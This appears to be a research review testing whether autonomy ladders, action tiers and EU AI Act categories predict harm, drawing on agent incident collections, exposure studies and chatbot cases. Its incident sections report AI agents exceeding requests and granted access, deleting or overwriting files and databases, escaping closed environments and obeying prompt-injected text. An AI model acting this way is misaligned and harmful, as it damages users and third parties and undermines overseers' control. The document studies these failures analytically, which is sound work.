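| 4 | Pay directly, as with a cryptocurrency transfer |

He calls these grades payment autonomy, but they mostly describe the action space, since a clerk might still have to approve every transfer at grade 4. Unlike the common ladder, they usefully separate payments through a company that may be able to refund mistakes from cryptocurrency transfers, which have no such intermediary. People agreed with the model's grades 83% of the time, with a kappa of 0.42, so individual labels are only moderately reliable.

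The number of servers that can execute payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. The method can give early notice: a wallet tool for the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase appeared on GitHub in January 2025, three months before the official one. But a count of servers doesn't measure the number or size of the payments agents made. It also misses private tools, which Stein acknowledges may include the ones with the highest stakes.

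### Why a browser has no tier of its own

A browser click can open a news article, accept a contract or send a payment. Putting every general tool in the top tier would be cautious, but the tier would then include at least 45% of downloads. If downloads matched real exposure, its lift could be at most about 2.2. A lower tier would suit most browser clicks, which are harmless, but it would hide the dangerous ones.

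Stein suggests making permissions depend on the context of each tool call and requiring a person to authenticate large transfers. An operator could then let the agent browse freely but stop it at a bank's payment page. For monitoring, he proposes tracking "skills", which are published instructions for doing a particular job with an agent's tools. He reasons that the stakes are easier to judge from a skill for filing taxes than from the browser it uses.

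In his data, general tools grew from 41% to 50% of downloads over the 16 months, and 94% of general-purpose server downloads were of servers that could act. If that growth continues, tool lists will become less and less informative.

### The missing denominators

Even together, the two studies leave most of the ladder without a measure of exposure.

| Rung or activity | Closest available figure | What is missing |
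|---|---|---|
| Text-only deployments | None | Both studies cover only agents with tools |
| Agents reading data | 31.7% of downloads | The number of calls |
| Reversible changes | None | A way to separate them from other actions |
| Payments | 1,578 servers, about 8% of those studied | The number and size of payments |
| Irreversible actions | 0.8% of calls to one company's models | The share of tasks, and other companies' models |

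The missing figure for text-only systems is the most serious gap for comparing tiers, because counts of chatbot incidents can't be turned into rates without it.

### Evidence from later in 2026

No later study seems to have repeated the scoring of actions by consequence, though several measured how much agents work. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of active users of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work, grew more than fivefold in the first half of the year. More than 10% of users ran at least three agents at once at some point each week. The share of individual users who gave Codex a task that would take an experienced person over eight hours rose nearly tenfold. A model estimated those task lengths, using a 0.1% sample of individual users who had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data (Axios, *AI agents are here for real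 this time*, 2026).

When people run more agents, they have less attention for each one. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour that the company's employees worked. Even employees in non-technical jobs would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Many build tools to monitor the agents instead. A human may therefore still be "involved" in most calls, as in the February study, but check a much smaller part of the work.

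Kharazian (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, reaches the more reassuring conclusion that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours. In data from the corporate card company Ramp, Sunday's share of the text that businesses processed with AI fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as its share of card transactions. Agents working around the clock would push that share towards one-seventh, or 14%. The data is better evidence that employees start the work than that they supervise it, because an unsupervised agent that answers customers' e-mail would also process less text on Sundays if customers mostly write on weekdays.

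## Incident collections on agents that act

The numerator of a harm rate has to come from incident reports. In 2026, four research teams collected and sorted such reports about agents.

Kumar and colleagues built the Agent Incident Registry, which covers real harm as well as weaknesses that researchers have only demonstrated. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu et al., 2026) is a Carnegie Mellon University study that looked for breakdowns between agents and the people who use or encounter them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) examines coding agents that damaged or leaked files. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam et al., 2026) presents ROGUE-AI, a system that collects incident reports and rebuilds some of the incidents offline to test what caused the harm.

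| Collection | Sources | What qualifies | Size | Who labelled it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registry (Kumar and colleagues) | 17 kinds, including incident databases, security advisories and the press | Events with an agent-specific mechanism, such as tool use | 487 records | One curator, then a reviewer who could see the labels |
| Carnegie Mellon (Wang, Zhu and colleagues) | Two public incident databases | Actual failures that arose between a deployed agent and people | 695 incidents | Two researchers |
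| File misuse (Zhong and colleagues) | Mostly GitHub issues, where users report faults | Coding agents misusing their access to files | 207 incidents and exploits | Researchers and an AI agent |
| ROGUE-AI (Wang, Alam and colleagues) | Web searches by AI agents | An action the agent chose caused harm or served an attacker | 199 incidents | Two language models, with a third settling disagreements |

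The word "incident" means something different in each row. Only 184 of the registry's 487 records and 72 of ROGUE-AI's 199 incidents involve realised harm. The file study's 207 cases include 49 exploits, attacks that somebody showed to be possible. The Carnegie Mellon study requires an actual failure, but it counts chatbots and smart speakers as agents.

### The registry's rise from 8% to 54%

In 336 of the registry's records, a generative AI system itself took the action. The share with realised harm is 8% for assistants, 8% for copilots that need approval, 24% for semi-autonomous systems and 54% for fully autonomous ones. Kumar and colleagues warn against reading these figures as strong support for sorting by autonomy.

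The counts behind the percentages, given in the table below, explain why. Field reports describe attacks and failures in real use, while research reports describe weaknesses that someone disclosed to a vendor or demonstrated.

| Autonomy | Field reports with harm | Research reports with harm | All reports with harm | Field reports as a share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 6 of 7 | 1 of 76 | 7 of 83 (8%) | 8% |
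| Needs approval | 2 of 2 | 0 of 23 | 2 of 25 (8%) | 8% |
| Semi-autonomous | 40 of 52 | 0 of 117 | 40 of 169 (24%) | 31% |
| Fully autonomous | 30 of 33 | 2 of 26 | 32 of 59 (54%) | 56% |

At every level of autonomy, nearly all field reports involve harm and almost no research reports do. Most records about assistants come from researchers, while most records about fully autonomous systems come from the field, so the rise from 8% to 54% mainly reflects the source of the reports.

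Kumar and colleagues also recalculated the shares for the whole registry as if every autonomy level had the same mix of report types. The shares were then 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, with no steady rise. The 41% figure is especially unreliable because the approval group has only one or two records in some categories.

This adjustment doesn't show that autonomy is harmless either. If autonomous agents do more damage in use, they will generate more field reports, and equalising the mix would remove part of that effect. Security researchers may also prefer to test popular assistants. The registry isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

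Even without this problem, the percentages wouldn't measure how often sessions cause harm, because the data leaves out sessions in which nothing went wrong.

The figures also depend heavily on a few sources. Excluding one research website raises the overall share of records with realised harm from 24% to 31%, and excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40%. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which could have influenced what they collected and how they labelled it.

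### Reach and repair at two levels of autonomy

Wang, Zhu and colleagues coded 453 incidents as low autonomy, meaning a person took part at every step, and 242 as high autonomy, meaning the agent acted on its own between points of human involvement. Two researchers independently coded a fifth of the incidents and agreed almost perfectly on this distinction (kappa 0.95).

They then sorted the failures into 12 modes and found all 12 at both levels. This is partly a result of the method, as they acknowledge. They derived the modes from a collection in which low-autonomy incidents predominate, so a collection of mostly autonomous agents might have produced different ones. But some modes are much more common at one level:

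| Failure mode | Low autonomy (453) | High autonomy (242) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody had time to stop the action | 6 (1%) | 54 (22%) |
| Access extended beyond its original purpose | 16 (4%) | 28 (12%) |
| No effective repair | 22 (5%) | 20 (8%) |
| The agent went beyond the request | 170 (38%) | 91 (38%) |
| Unhealthy dependency on the agent | 49 (11%) | 5 (2%) |

An incident can have several failure modes. The first row has the largest difference, but this is close to what "high autonomy" means, since an agent that works between check-ins leaves people fewer chances to stop it. The figures are shares of incidents, and Wang, Zhu and colleagues do not draw conclusions from them about how common each failure is in use.

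The more useful finding is that the same failure mode took a different form at high autonomy. At low autonomy, an undetected error usually stayed in a finished piece of text until somebody checked it or acted on it. At high autonomy, the error could spread into other systems before that. A coding agent from Lovable wrote an access check that let in the people it should have blocked. More than 170 applications went live with the flaw, and one of them exposed 18,697 user records, belonging to people who may never have used the agent.

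Repair also changed as autonomy increased. At low autonomy, the problem was usually a statement, such as a false claim about someone, which the company could in principle correct, although the correction didn't always last. At high autonomy, someone had to undo an action, which was possible only if the action hadn't destroyed the means of undoing it. One agent tested what it could do with a gym's booking system and removed another member from a waiting list. When asked to undo this, it reported that it couldn't restore the member's place.

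These contrasts support an autonomy scale less than they seem to. Many of the low-autonomy systems were chatbots that could only produce text, while the high-autonomy ones had tools. The change from wrong statements to wrong actions may therefore come from the tools and not from the absence of a human. One exception in the data is consistent with this explanation. In an incident that Wang, Zhu and colleagues code as low autonomy, a smart speaker sent a recording of a couple's private conversation to one of the husband's employees, and nobody could undo the disclosure. The high-autonomy incidents also fall mostly in the later years of a collection that spans a decade, so some of the differences may be between old and new products.

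### Damage to files

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports about coding agents, published between February 2024 and March 2026. They set aside 83 that described a flaw without a demonstrated effect, which left 158 incidents with confirmed harm and 49 exploits.

Unwanted writes made up 44% of these 207 cases, deletions 39% and leaks of secrets 17%. The writes included replacing source code with placeholders and emptying files. Overwriting the only copy of a file destroys its contents just as permanent deletion does, but a simple ladder would put the overwrite on the rung for reversible changes, because it is a file edit, and the deletion at the top.

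Among the cases where the outcome of recovery was known, 40% were unrecoverable:

| Recovery | Share of cases with known recoverability |
|---|---|
| Easy, for example through version control | 31% |
| Possible with substantial effort | 29% |
| Some data permanently lost | 17% |
| All the data permanently lost | 23% |

The true share of unrecoverable mistakes is probably much lower, because someone who gets a file back with one command has little reason to complain publicly. The 207 cases also include exploits, so the 40% doesn't only measure harm that people suffered.

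In 42% of cases, the damage reached beyond the project the agent was working on, to system files, personal files or stored secrets. These mostly belong to the user, not to third parties, but the cases show that a list of project files can badly understate what an agent can damage.

### Real harm and demonstrated attacks

ROGUE-AI's 199 incidents fall into ten settings and nine causes. Coding agents account for 67 incidents, and payments and trading for only 10. The largest cause overall is the "untrusted instruction", in which an agent obeys text from a source such as a web page or e-mail. It explains 82 incidents (41%), but it nearly disappears when only real harm counts:

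| | Attacks demonstrated on products (89) | Harm in the wild (72) |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker was involved | 88 | 10 |
| Prompt injection (an attacker's text redirected the agent) | 76 | 2 |

The remaining 38 incidents come from AI companies' own evaluations and from reports about attack campaigns.

Data loss was the most common harm, occurring in 32 of the 72 incidents with real harm (44%), followed by data disclosure and escapes from a closed environment, with 10 each. The most common cause was a wrong target, in 23 incidents (32%), where the agent acted on the wrong database, folder, recipient or amount. The full set of 199 incidents included only 25 wrong-target cases, so nearly all of them caused real harm. Another 21 of the 72 involved "unchecked authority", where an agent took a serious step without the confirmation or limit that a human process would have required.

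A wrong target is hard to anticipate from a list of tools, because the same command would have been fine on another target. Wang, Alam and colleagues tested this kind of explanation in 108 replications of 96 incidents. Nearly all the replications had a control version that removed only the hazard blamed in the incident report. For example, an agent's tests might use the live database in one version and a temporary database in the other. Five models caused harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% of sessions without it.

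Differences between replications explained 75% of the variation in harm rates, while differences between models explained only 2%. Loss rates in the database experiments also varied most between tasks. These results are good evidence that a deployment's surroundings matter, but the harm rates don't apply to ordinary work because the researchers picked situations in which something had already gone wrong.

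The replications also test human approval more cleanly than the incident counts do. When a simulated user approved only the actions the task called for, none of the five models caused harm in any of 135 sessions. Real users are less careful than the simulated one, but the result shows that a good check can stop serious mistakes by an agent with the same tools.

### Irreversible actions, third-party systems or high autonomy?

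Irreversible harm is prominent in two of the collections, but "no effective repair" appears in only 6% of the Carnegie Mellon incidents. The gap arises because the collections cover different kinds of incidents, and a study of damaged files will include more lost data than a collection full of chatbots, where the usual harm is bad text. ROGUE-AI's data-loss label also doesn't distinguish data that the owner later restored from data that was permanently lost. The collections support the claim that failed recovery makes mistakes serious, but they don't show that agents make more mistakes when an action is irreversible.

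Third-party systems are even harder to assess, because none of the four studies reports how many incidents involved systems that belonged to someone other than the operator or user. Some of ROGUE-AI's 20 disclosures and escapes clearly affected outsiders. Even if all of them did, they would be fewer than the 32 cases of data loss, some of which may also have affected outsiders.

The raw counts conflict on autonomy. Fully autonomous systems have the registry's highest share of realised harm, but nearly two-thirds of the Carnegie Mellon incidents happened at low autonomy. Neither result accounts for how much people use each kind of system. In the file study, automatic approval contributed to 80 of the 290 reports (28%), but nobody knows what share of those tools' sessions used it. Approval prompts with too little information about what a command would do contributed to 31 reports, some of which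 are among the 80.

The collections can't show whether the uses that the AI Act classes as high-risk are more dangerous than others. The registry's scope excludes non-generative systems that decide people's eligibility or rank them, which are central to the Act's Annex III. ROGUE-AI requires an action through a tool, so it would also leave out a program that only gives a recruiter a biased list. Coding agents dominate the remaining incidents, and the Act doesn't normally class them as high-risk.

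### Why 40% cannot be divided by 0.8%

Someone might calculate the lift of irreversible actions (their share of harm divided by their share of exposure) as 50, by dividing the 40% of file cases that were unrecoverable by the 0.8% of tool calls that Anthropic's study judged irreversible.

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, identify three things that a raw count of incidents mixes together. As a formula:

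reported incidents = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × share of harm that gets reported

The division accounts for exposure but ignores the last factor. In the invented example below, irreversible actions are no more likely to go wrong than any others:

| | Irreversible actions | Reversible actions |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 8,000 (0.8%) | 992,000 (99.2%) |
| Mistakes, at one per thousand actions | 8 | 992 |
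| Mistakes that people report | 8 | 12 |
| Share of all reports | 40% | 60% |

The calculated lift is 50, even though the true lift by number of mistakes is 1. The entire difference is because people report every irreversible mistake but only about one in 83 of the others.

The two percentages also measure different things, because Anthropic classified actions and the file study classified outcomes. Overwriting the only copy of a file may count as an ordinary edit under Anthropic's method and as an unrecoverable loss in the file study. The samples also differ, since the calls came from one company's customers doing all kinds of work, whereas the file reports concern 13 coding tools running on users' own computers.

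A valid calculation would measure harm and exposure in the same deployments and assign each deployment's tier before anyone knew the outcome. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends using operators' own audit data for this purpose, including near misses (failures caught before they took effect), which public collections rarely contain.

### Which incidents get recorded, and how often

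For an incident to enter a public database, someone has to detect the harm, recognise the AI's part in it, record it and report it. The database's maintainers then have to pick up the report and judge it to be in scope. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the biases at these stages multiply. If one kind of incident has an 80% chance of passing each of the six stages and another has a 50% chance, 26% of the first kind and under 2% of the second will reach the database. The first kind will look almost 17 times as common even if both happen equally often.

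Incident collections are most likely to record sudden, dramatic harm to people who can complain about it in English. They can easily include a wiped database but miss a slow drift towards unfair decisions, which may never have a clear date or make the news. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) adds that incident databases built on media coverage over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) describes a volunteer who submitted many reports to the AI Incident Database and stopped looking for more on an incident when they ran out of time or the articles offered nothing new.

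Trends in incident counts are also hard to interpret. ROGUE-AI includes 13 incidents without an attacker from 2025 and 77 from January to October 2026, while incidents with an attacker rose only from 50 to 59. More use, more attention and more dangerous agents could each explain the increase in incidents without an attacker. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that growing public interest in AI raises the number of reports, but that routine failures may get less coverage as the technology becomes familiar.

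Reports can be wrong as well. Wang, Alam and colleagues corrected 76 of the 253 incident records they first collected, usually changing a number, date or model name. They also found two records whose sources contradicted them. According to one headline, an AI agent had deleted a season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error.

The four collections overlap, so adding their totals would count some incidents several times. At least three include the deletion of a live database by Replit's coding agent in July 2025. The registry searches incident databases, and the Carnegie Mellon study draws on two of them. GitHub issues supplied 205 of the file study's 290 reports, and *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) found 547 safety failures in the same kind of source.

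Yet each source also misses many incidents. Wang, Zhu and colleagues compared incidents with "agent" in the title across their two databases and found 20 in one and 16 in the other, with only six in both. They also checked a sample of 280 entries that their search had left out and found 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate, the search missed about 230 incidents, or a quarter of those that qualified.

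### What the agent was allowed to do

A consequence tier depends on what a deployment could have changed, but incident reports usually describe only what it did change. The website of Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* says its records are coded for what the agent "could touch". But Kumar and colleagues report that tool access is unknown for all 487 records, and that too few sources cover reversibility, authority or the size of financial losses to analyze them.

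A test of consequence tiers becomes circular if incident reports don't state what each agent had permission to do. If an agent deletes a database, a researcher can infer that it had permission to do so and put it in the top tier. If an agent with the same permission misfiles a document, the researcher can't infer that permission from the report and puts the agent in a lower tier. The top tier will then seem dangerous only because the researcher used the damage to assign the tiers.

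Wang, Zhu and colleagues note that neither of their databases records the autonomy level, the number of actions since a person was last involved, or whether there was an approval step, so they had to infer the level from news reports. The registry's curator likewise coded the independence an agent showed during the event, not the level its operator had set.

Much of the missing information exists only in private logs. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan explain in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) that public reports leave out sensitive material, such as an agent's reasoning and browser history, which investigators need to find the cause of an incident. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, but Mengesha and colleagues observe that it doesn't require anyone to pool those reports or make them public.

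Companies may fill part of the gap. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), a coalition of more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia and Cisco, proposed in August that participants disclose certain agent mishaps and keep detailed records of them. Those records could help test consequence tiers if they listed every permission the agent held, including those it never used.

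## Harm from systems that only produce text or images

The ladder of actions puts text-only deployments in the lowest tier because their output changes nothing until somebody acts on it. The Agent Incident Registry includes 36 records in which somebody acted on such output. Kumar and colleagues found realised harm in 31 of them (86%), compared with 33% of the 380 records in which the agent itself acted.

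### Why 31 out of 36 is not a rate

The two percentages don't show that text is more dangerous than action. Many of the 380 records are researchers' reports of weaknesses, whereas bad advice usually becomes news only when somebody follows it and is harmed. The 31 harmful cases also don't show how often acting on an AI's output leads to harm, because the registry doesn't count how many people acted on one.

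The 36 records also leave out much of the harm that text and images cause. Kumar and colleagues exclude deepfakes (realistic fabricated images, video or audio of people), audits of biased output, and most cases in which someone merely gets a model to break its safety rules. Each record counts once, however many people were affected, and one of the 31 harmful cases involved more than 30,000 downloads.

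The registry shows that people act on AI output and are sometimes harmed as a result. Individual cases show more clearly the several ways this harm happens.

### Deaths after conversations with chatbots

The most serious allegations concern people who died after long conversations with a chatbot. Families have sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. ChatGPT can now also run agents, but these claims are about its conversations.

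| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 20 May 2025 | A federal judge allows most of a mother's suit against Character.AI over her son's death to go ahead |
| By June 2026 | Character.AI has settled with families, and Florida has sued OpenAI |
| October 2026 | The settled cases end in dismissal, and Character.AI is in bankruptcy |
| 14 October 2026 | Eight more US states sue OpenAI |
| 16 October 2026 | Lawyers announce three further suits against OpenAI, one over the death of a 15-year-old |

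According to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a review of court records published by an app company, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury by 25 October. The May 2025 ruling didn't establish liability, because at that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether the case may continue. Neither a settlement nor the bankruptcy establishes fault. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026) links the bankruptcy to weak revenue as well as the lawsuits.

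The number of suits is a poor measure of the harm, because the eight states' suits are closer to one set of allegations filed eight times than to eight separate investigations. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that the states coordinated their suits, used the same outside lawyers and filed long identical passages. Many of the claims also resemble earlier ones against the social media company Meta.

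*Another parent has filed a wrongful death suit against OpenAI* (Washenko, 2026) describes a suit alleging that ChatGPT did too little to prevent a suicide. In CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*, a mother alleges that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. The first claim could be true even if the person would have been in the same danger without the chatbot, while the second could be true only if the chatbot created or increased the danger.

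Incremental loss is the harm a system causes beyond what would have happened anyway. Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot and, without it, 10 in every 100,000 of them would die by suicide in a year. Then 10,000 users would die that year even if the chatbot had no effect, and many would have talked to it beforehand. A chatbot that raised the risk by 1% would cause 100 more deaths, which would be terrible but very hard to detect in the total. Individual cases can show how a conversation went wrong, but measuring the overall effect would require comparing users with similar people who didn't use the chatbot.

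If even a few of the allegations are true, the lowest tier contains some of the most severe harm any AI product has caused. The other classifications have much the same problem, since a companion chatbot is also at the lowest autonomy level and usually has only transparency duties under the AI Act.

### Professionals who pass on invented content

In 2025 the consultancy Deloitte gave Australia's employment department a report that cited nonexistent works and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. A university researcher noticed the errors. Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed that it had used a generative AI model and repaid part of its fee of about A$440,000. The exact part the model played in the errors is not fully clear. The department kept the report's recommendations, so the main known losses were money and trust.

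The model's errors caused harm even though it had no access to the department's systems. Deloitte's staff were supposed to check its output before it reached the client, but they missed the errors.

Lawyers have presented information invented by AI systems in court. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) sorted 499 publicly reported incidents by what went wrong and who was harmed. All but one of the incidents in which invented content damaged someone's civil liberties involved false information presented to a court. They attribute these cases both to the system inventing something and to the user not checking it.

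A careful reader can catch a made-up reference by checking whether it exists. This makes such errors a favourable case for the ladder, which relies on people to stop bad text. But people missed them even in offices where checking is part of the job, so people who ask a chatbot about their health or debts probably miss errors more often.

### People who never used the system

Most of the incidents that Li, Bickersteth and colleagues examined harmed people who had not used the system. Malicious use was the most common failure, contributing to 198 of the 499 incidents, and many of those involved deepfakes. For example, fraudsters impersonated company executives to obtain money, and others made pornographic images of people without their knowledge.

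| Output | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Text, including computer code | 219 |
| Images | 93 |
| Video | 76 |
| Audio | 49 |
| More than one kind | 62 |

These are counts of reports, and sensational deepfakes probably get more coverage than ordinary errors. When it was unclear from a report whether anyone had been harmed, the researchers assumed the worst plausible outcome, so some of the 499 incidents may have harmed no one. In one, a chatbot persuaded a user to have a dog put down, and the researchers coded the incident as though the decision had been wrong.

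In an earlier analysis of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI, Velázquez and colleagues found that most harmed the person using the system. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues argue that generative AI is different because it lets a user harm others at little risk to themselves. The two teams used different incidents and methods, which could explain part of the difference in their findings, but the argument fits the deepfake cases well.

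Deepfakes are a harder problem for the ladder than bad advice. A sexual image of a real person can humiliate them even if every viewer knows it is fake, so nobody has to believe the image or do more than share it. Human review, the usual safeguard, doesn't help when the reviewer is the person who requested the image to hurt somebody.

An operator's internal tiers also can't stop an operator who means harm. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues found that every tool they could identify behind such sexual images used an openly available model, such as Stable Diffusion, which people can run on their own computers. The AI Act's new ban on systems that make these images at least applies to whoever supplies the tool, whatever tier they would have chosen for it.

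### The school strike in Minab

People also act on AI output in war. Maven, a system from the software company Palantir, helps military staff find and select targets. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

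The software's role in that strike is disputed. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not released the findings of its inquiry by 26 November.

Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude model at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026).

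If the system only recommended targets, it would be on the bottom rung of the ladder, and at a low autonomy level because people decided whether to strike. But a thousand strikes in a day is an average of one every 86 seconds. Many teams may have worked at once, and they may have checked some targets long before, so we can't tell from the average how carefully anyone reviewed a particular target. Still, the pace is a reason not to classify advice as low-risk just because a person makes the decision.

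The AI Act has no class for this use at all, since it excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes.

### How incidents fall into the AI Act's categories

Reported incidents involving civilian uses of AI can be sorted into the Act's categories. The best-known attempt, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's AI Incident Tracker, currently puts 5% of incidents in the prohibited category, 26% in the high-risk category and 69% in the two lower categories. The initiative's earlier *Risk Classification Overview* put 3% in the prohibited category and 35% in the high-risk category.

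The high-risk share probably fell at least partly because the software relabelled some older incidents. The counts on the earlier page imply about 1,200 incidents, of which about 430 were high-risk. The tracker now covers 1,600, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, and the 26% labelled high-risk comes to about 416. If the old labels had stayed the same, none of the roughly 400 added incidents could have been high-risk.

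Around half of reported incidents now come from systems that generate video, voices or images, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *incident timeline*. These systems return media to a user and would mostly be in the lowest tier, so that tier accounts for a large share of known incidents even without counting chatbots. Calculating an incident rate would also require a figure for how much people use these systems.

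The appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database September 2024* (2024) lists 641 AI uses, almost 30% of them high-risk. As a rough comparison, dividing the high-risk share of the tracker's incidents by 30% gives about 0.9 with the current figure and 1.2 with the earlier one. Relabelling alone could therefore move the high-risk class from slightly more dangerous than average to slightly less.

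The database counts kinds of use, not how much each is used, and the appliedAI Institute classified them in 2023 without the exemption for minor tasks, so neither number is a real lift.

The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), its first review of the lists of prohibited and high-risk AI uses, drew on incident databases as well as consultations. Many member states thought it was too early to change the high-risk list, partly because the rules for high-risk uses didn't yet apply. One suggested considering a ban on AI intended to develop or distribute malware that could damage critical infrastructure, which would include systems that produce only text if they were intended to write such code. The Commission thought other EU laws seemed to cover the danger, but said it would keep watching.

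### Who assigns the labels

A language model assigns the tracker's labels from reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection that anyone can submit to. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the original method. The model first summarised an incident and classified its risks. It then rated the severity of each kind of harm separately, using a structured list of harms that left out the reports' commentary because the commentary had led to mistakes. Spot checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's.

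The AI Act category is the weakest label. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers and eight models classified the same ten incidents. The reviewers' agreement on the category was 0.56 on weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Four of the eight models agreed with the reviewers' final answers less often than chance would predict.

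Clearer instructions brought one model, Claude Opus 4.6, up to the level of the human reviewers. However, the researchers wrote those instructions after studying the models' mistakes on the same ten incidents, so the improvement may be smaller on new ones. The tracker's current shares also appear to predate the new instructions.

*RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) grouped 264,776 news reports, mainly in English and Chinese, into 54,386 incidents.

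| | MIT tracker | RiskNet |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 1,600 | 54,386 |
| Main source | Reports submitted to a public database | News archives |
| Model behind the labels | Claude Sonnet 4, when tested in June 2026 | A version of Qwen3-14B trained for the task |
| Test of the AI Act label | Ten incidents; half the models did worse than chance | 54% correct on held-out incidents |

RiskNet's category shares are unreliable despite its size, because the model that labels the incidents gets the category wrong 46% of the time. The same model was right 94% of the time about whether an incident happened before or after a system's release, and 80% of the time about whether a person or an AI caused it. The number of incidents is also uncertain. In a test, the software split reports of 351 known incidents into 476, and if it did the same everywhere, RiskNet would contain about 40,000 distinct incidents.

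Models probably struggle with this label in both projects because news reports rarely state the provider's intended purpose, which usually determines whether a system is high-risk. A journalist describing a harmful chatbot conversation has no reason to quote the product's documentation. *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* notes that the Act doesn't clearly define what separates limited from minimal risk, so a few keywords could often change which one a benchmark scenario fits. Most text and image incidents probably belong in those two categories.

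### Severity by category

Nobody seems to have published a table of the tracker's incidents by both AI Act category and severity, though visitors to its website can filter by both. A test of the Act's classes would need such a table, even if it could only describe how serious the reported incidents were.

In *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026) analysed 1,498 incidents from the tracker. Their data included the AI Act category, but they compared kinds of harm rather than categories. Each incident has three severity ratings for each of ten kinds of harm: direct, indirect and inferred from the description. They first measured how far the ratings for each kind of harm extend towards the top of the scale, and then how unevenly the incidents are spread across the levels of all three ratings together.

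| Kind of harm | Direct severity score | Concentration index |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious content | 0.359 (highest) | 0.359 (lowest) |
| Financial | 0.306 | 0.391 |
| Physical | 0.273 | 0.438 |
| Infrastructure | 0.251 | 0.459 |
| Environmental | 0.250 (lowest) | 0.461 (highest) |

The first column doesn't show that harmful content is worse than physical injury. Every incident gets a rating for physical harm, and most involve none, so deaths in a few incidents hardly raise the score. Mylius also warns that a given severity level isn't necessarily equivalent across different kinds of harm. The score mainly shows that the database contains a lot of harmful content rated above the minimum.

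The second column is even easier to misread. Giudici and colleagues suggest that the kinds of harm with the highest concentration may deserve closer examination, though they warn that the index doesn't measure absolute severity. But a kind of harm rated the same in every incident would score 0.462 under their formula, almost exactly the value for environmental harm. An older page of the tracker, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Severity*, recorded only one incident with more than negligible direct environmental damage. Environmental harm therefore has the highest concentration because almost no incident involved any, and the low figure for malicious content is no reason to worry less about text and images.

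Adding the AI Act category to this analysis would be easy, but the result would be hard to interpret. The two reviewers in the June test agreed even less about severity (0.31) than about the category. The labels may also influence each other, because whoever assigns the category has read about the harm and may be quicker to call a system high-risk if somebody died.

### The reply from the ladder's defenders

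Defenders of the ladder can answer that none of this refutes it, because the ladder measures what a system can change directly, and a text-only system can't change anything that way. Deloitte's model couldn't have sent the report, and no chatbot can empty a bank account without a tool. Harm from text depends on what people do next, so it needs a separate measure.

A person who reads a system's text often has a chance to stop. Wang, Zhu and colleagues contrast two incidents. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a journalist for two hours that it loved him and that he didn't love his wife, but he could have closed the window at any time. When Replit's agent deleted a founder's database, the founder learned of it only afterwards. Being able to stop gives much less protection to someone in a crisis who has come to depend on a chatbot. It gives none to the subject of a deepfake, who can be harmed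 without ever using the system.

A separate measure for text could start from who relies on the output and how many people it reaches:

expected harm = number of outputs × share that are wrong × share that someone relies on × average harm

Suppose two hypothetical text-only systems are each wrong 1% of the time, and users follow half of the wrong answers. One gives a million cooking tips a month, and following a bad tip wastes $2 of food. The other recommends 10,000 drug doses a month to nurses, and following a bad recommendation does $20,000 of harm. The expected monthly harm is $10,000 for the first and $1 million for the second, although both are on the bottom rung. The medical-device categories described earlier separate such systems by grading the decision that depends on the output.

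The formula doesn't work for deepfakes, which can do harm without anyone relying on them. The relevant facts are instead whether the system will depict real people, what it will show them doing and how widely the result can spread.

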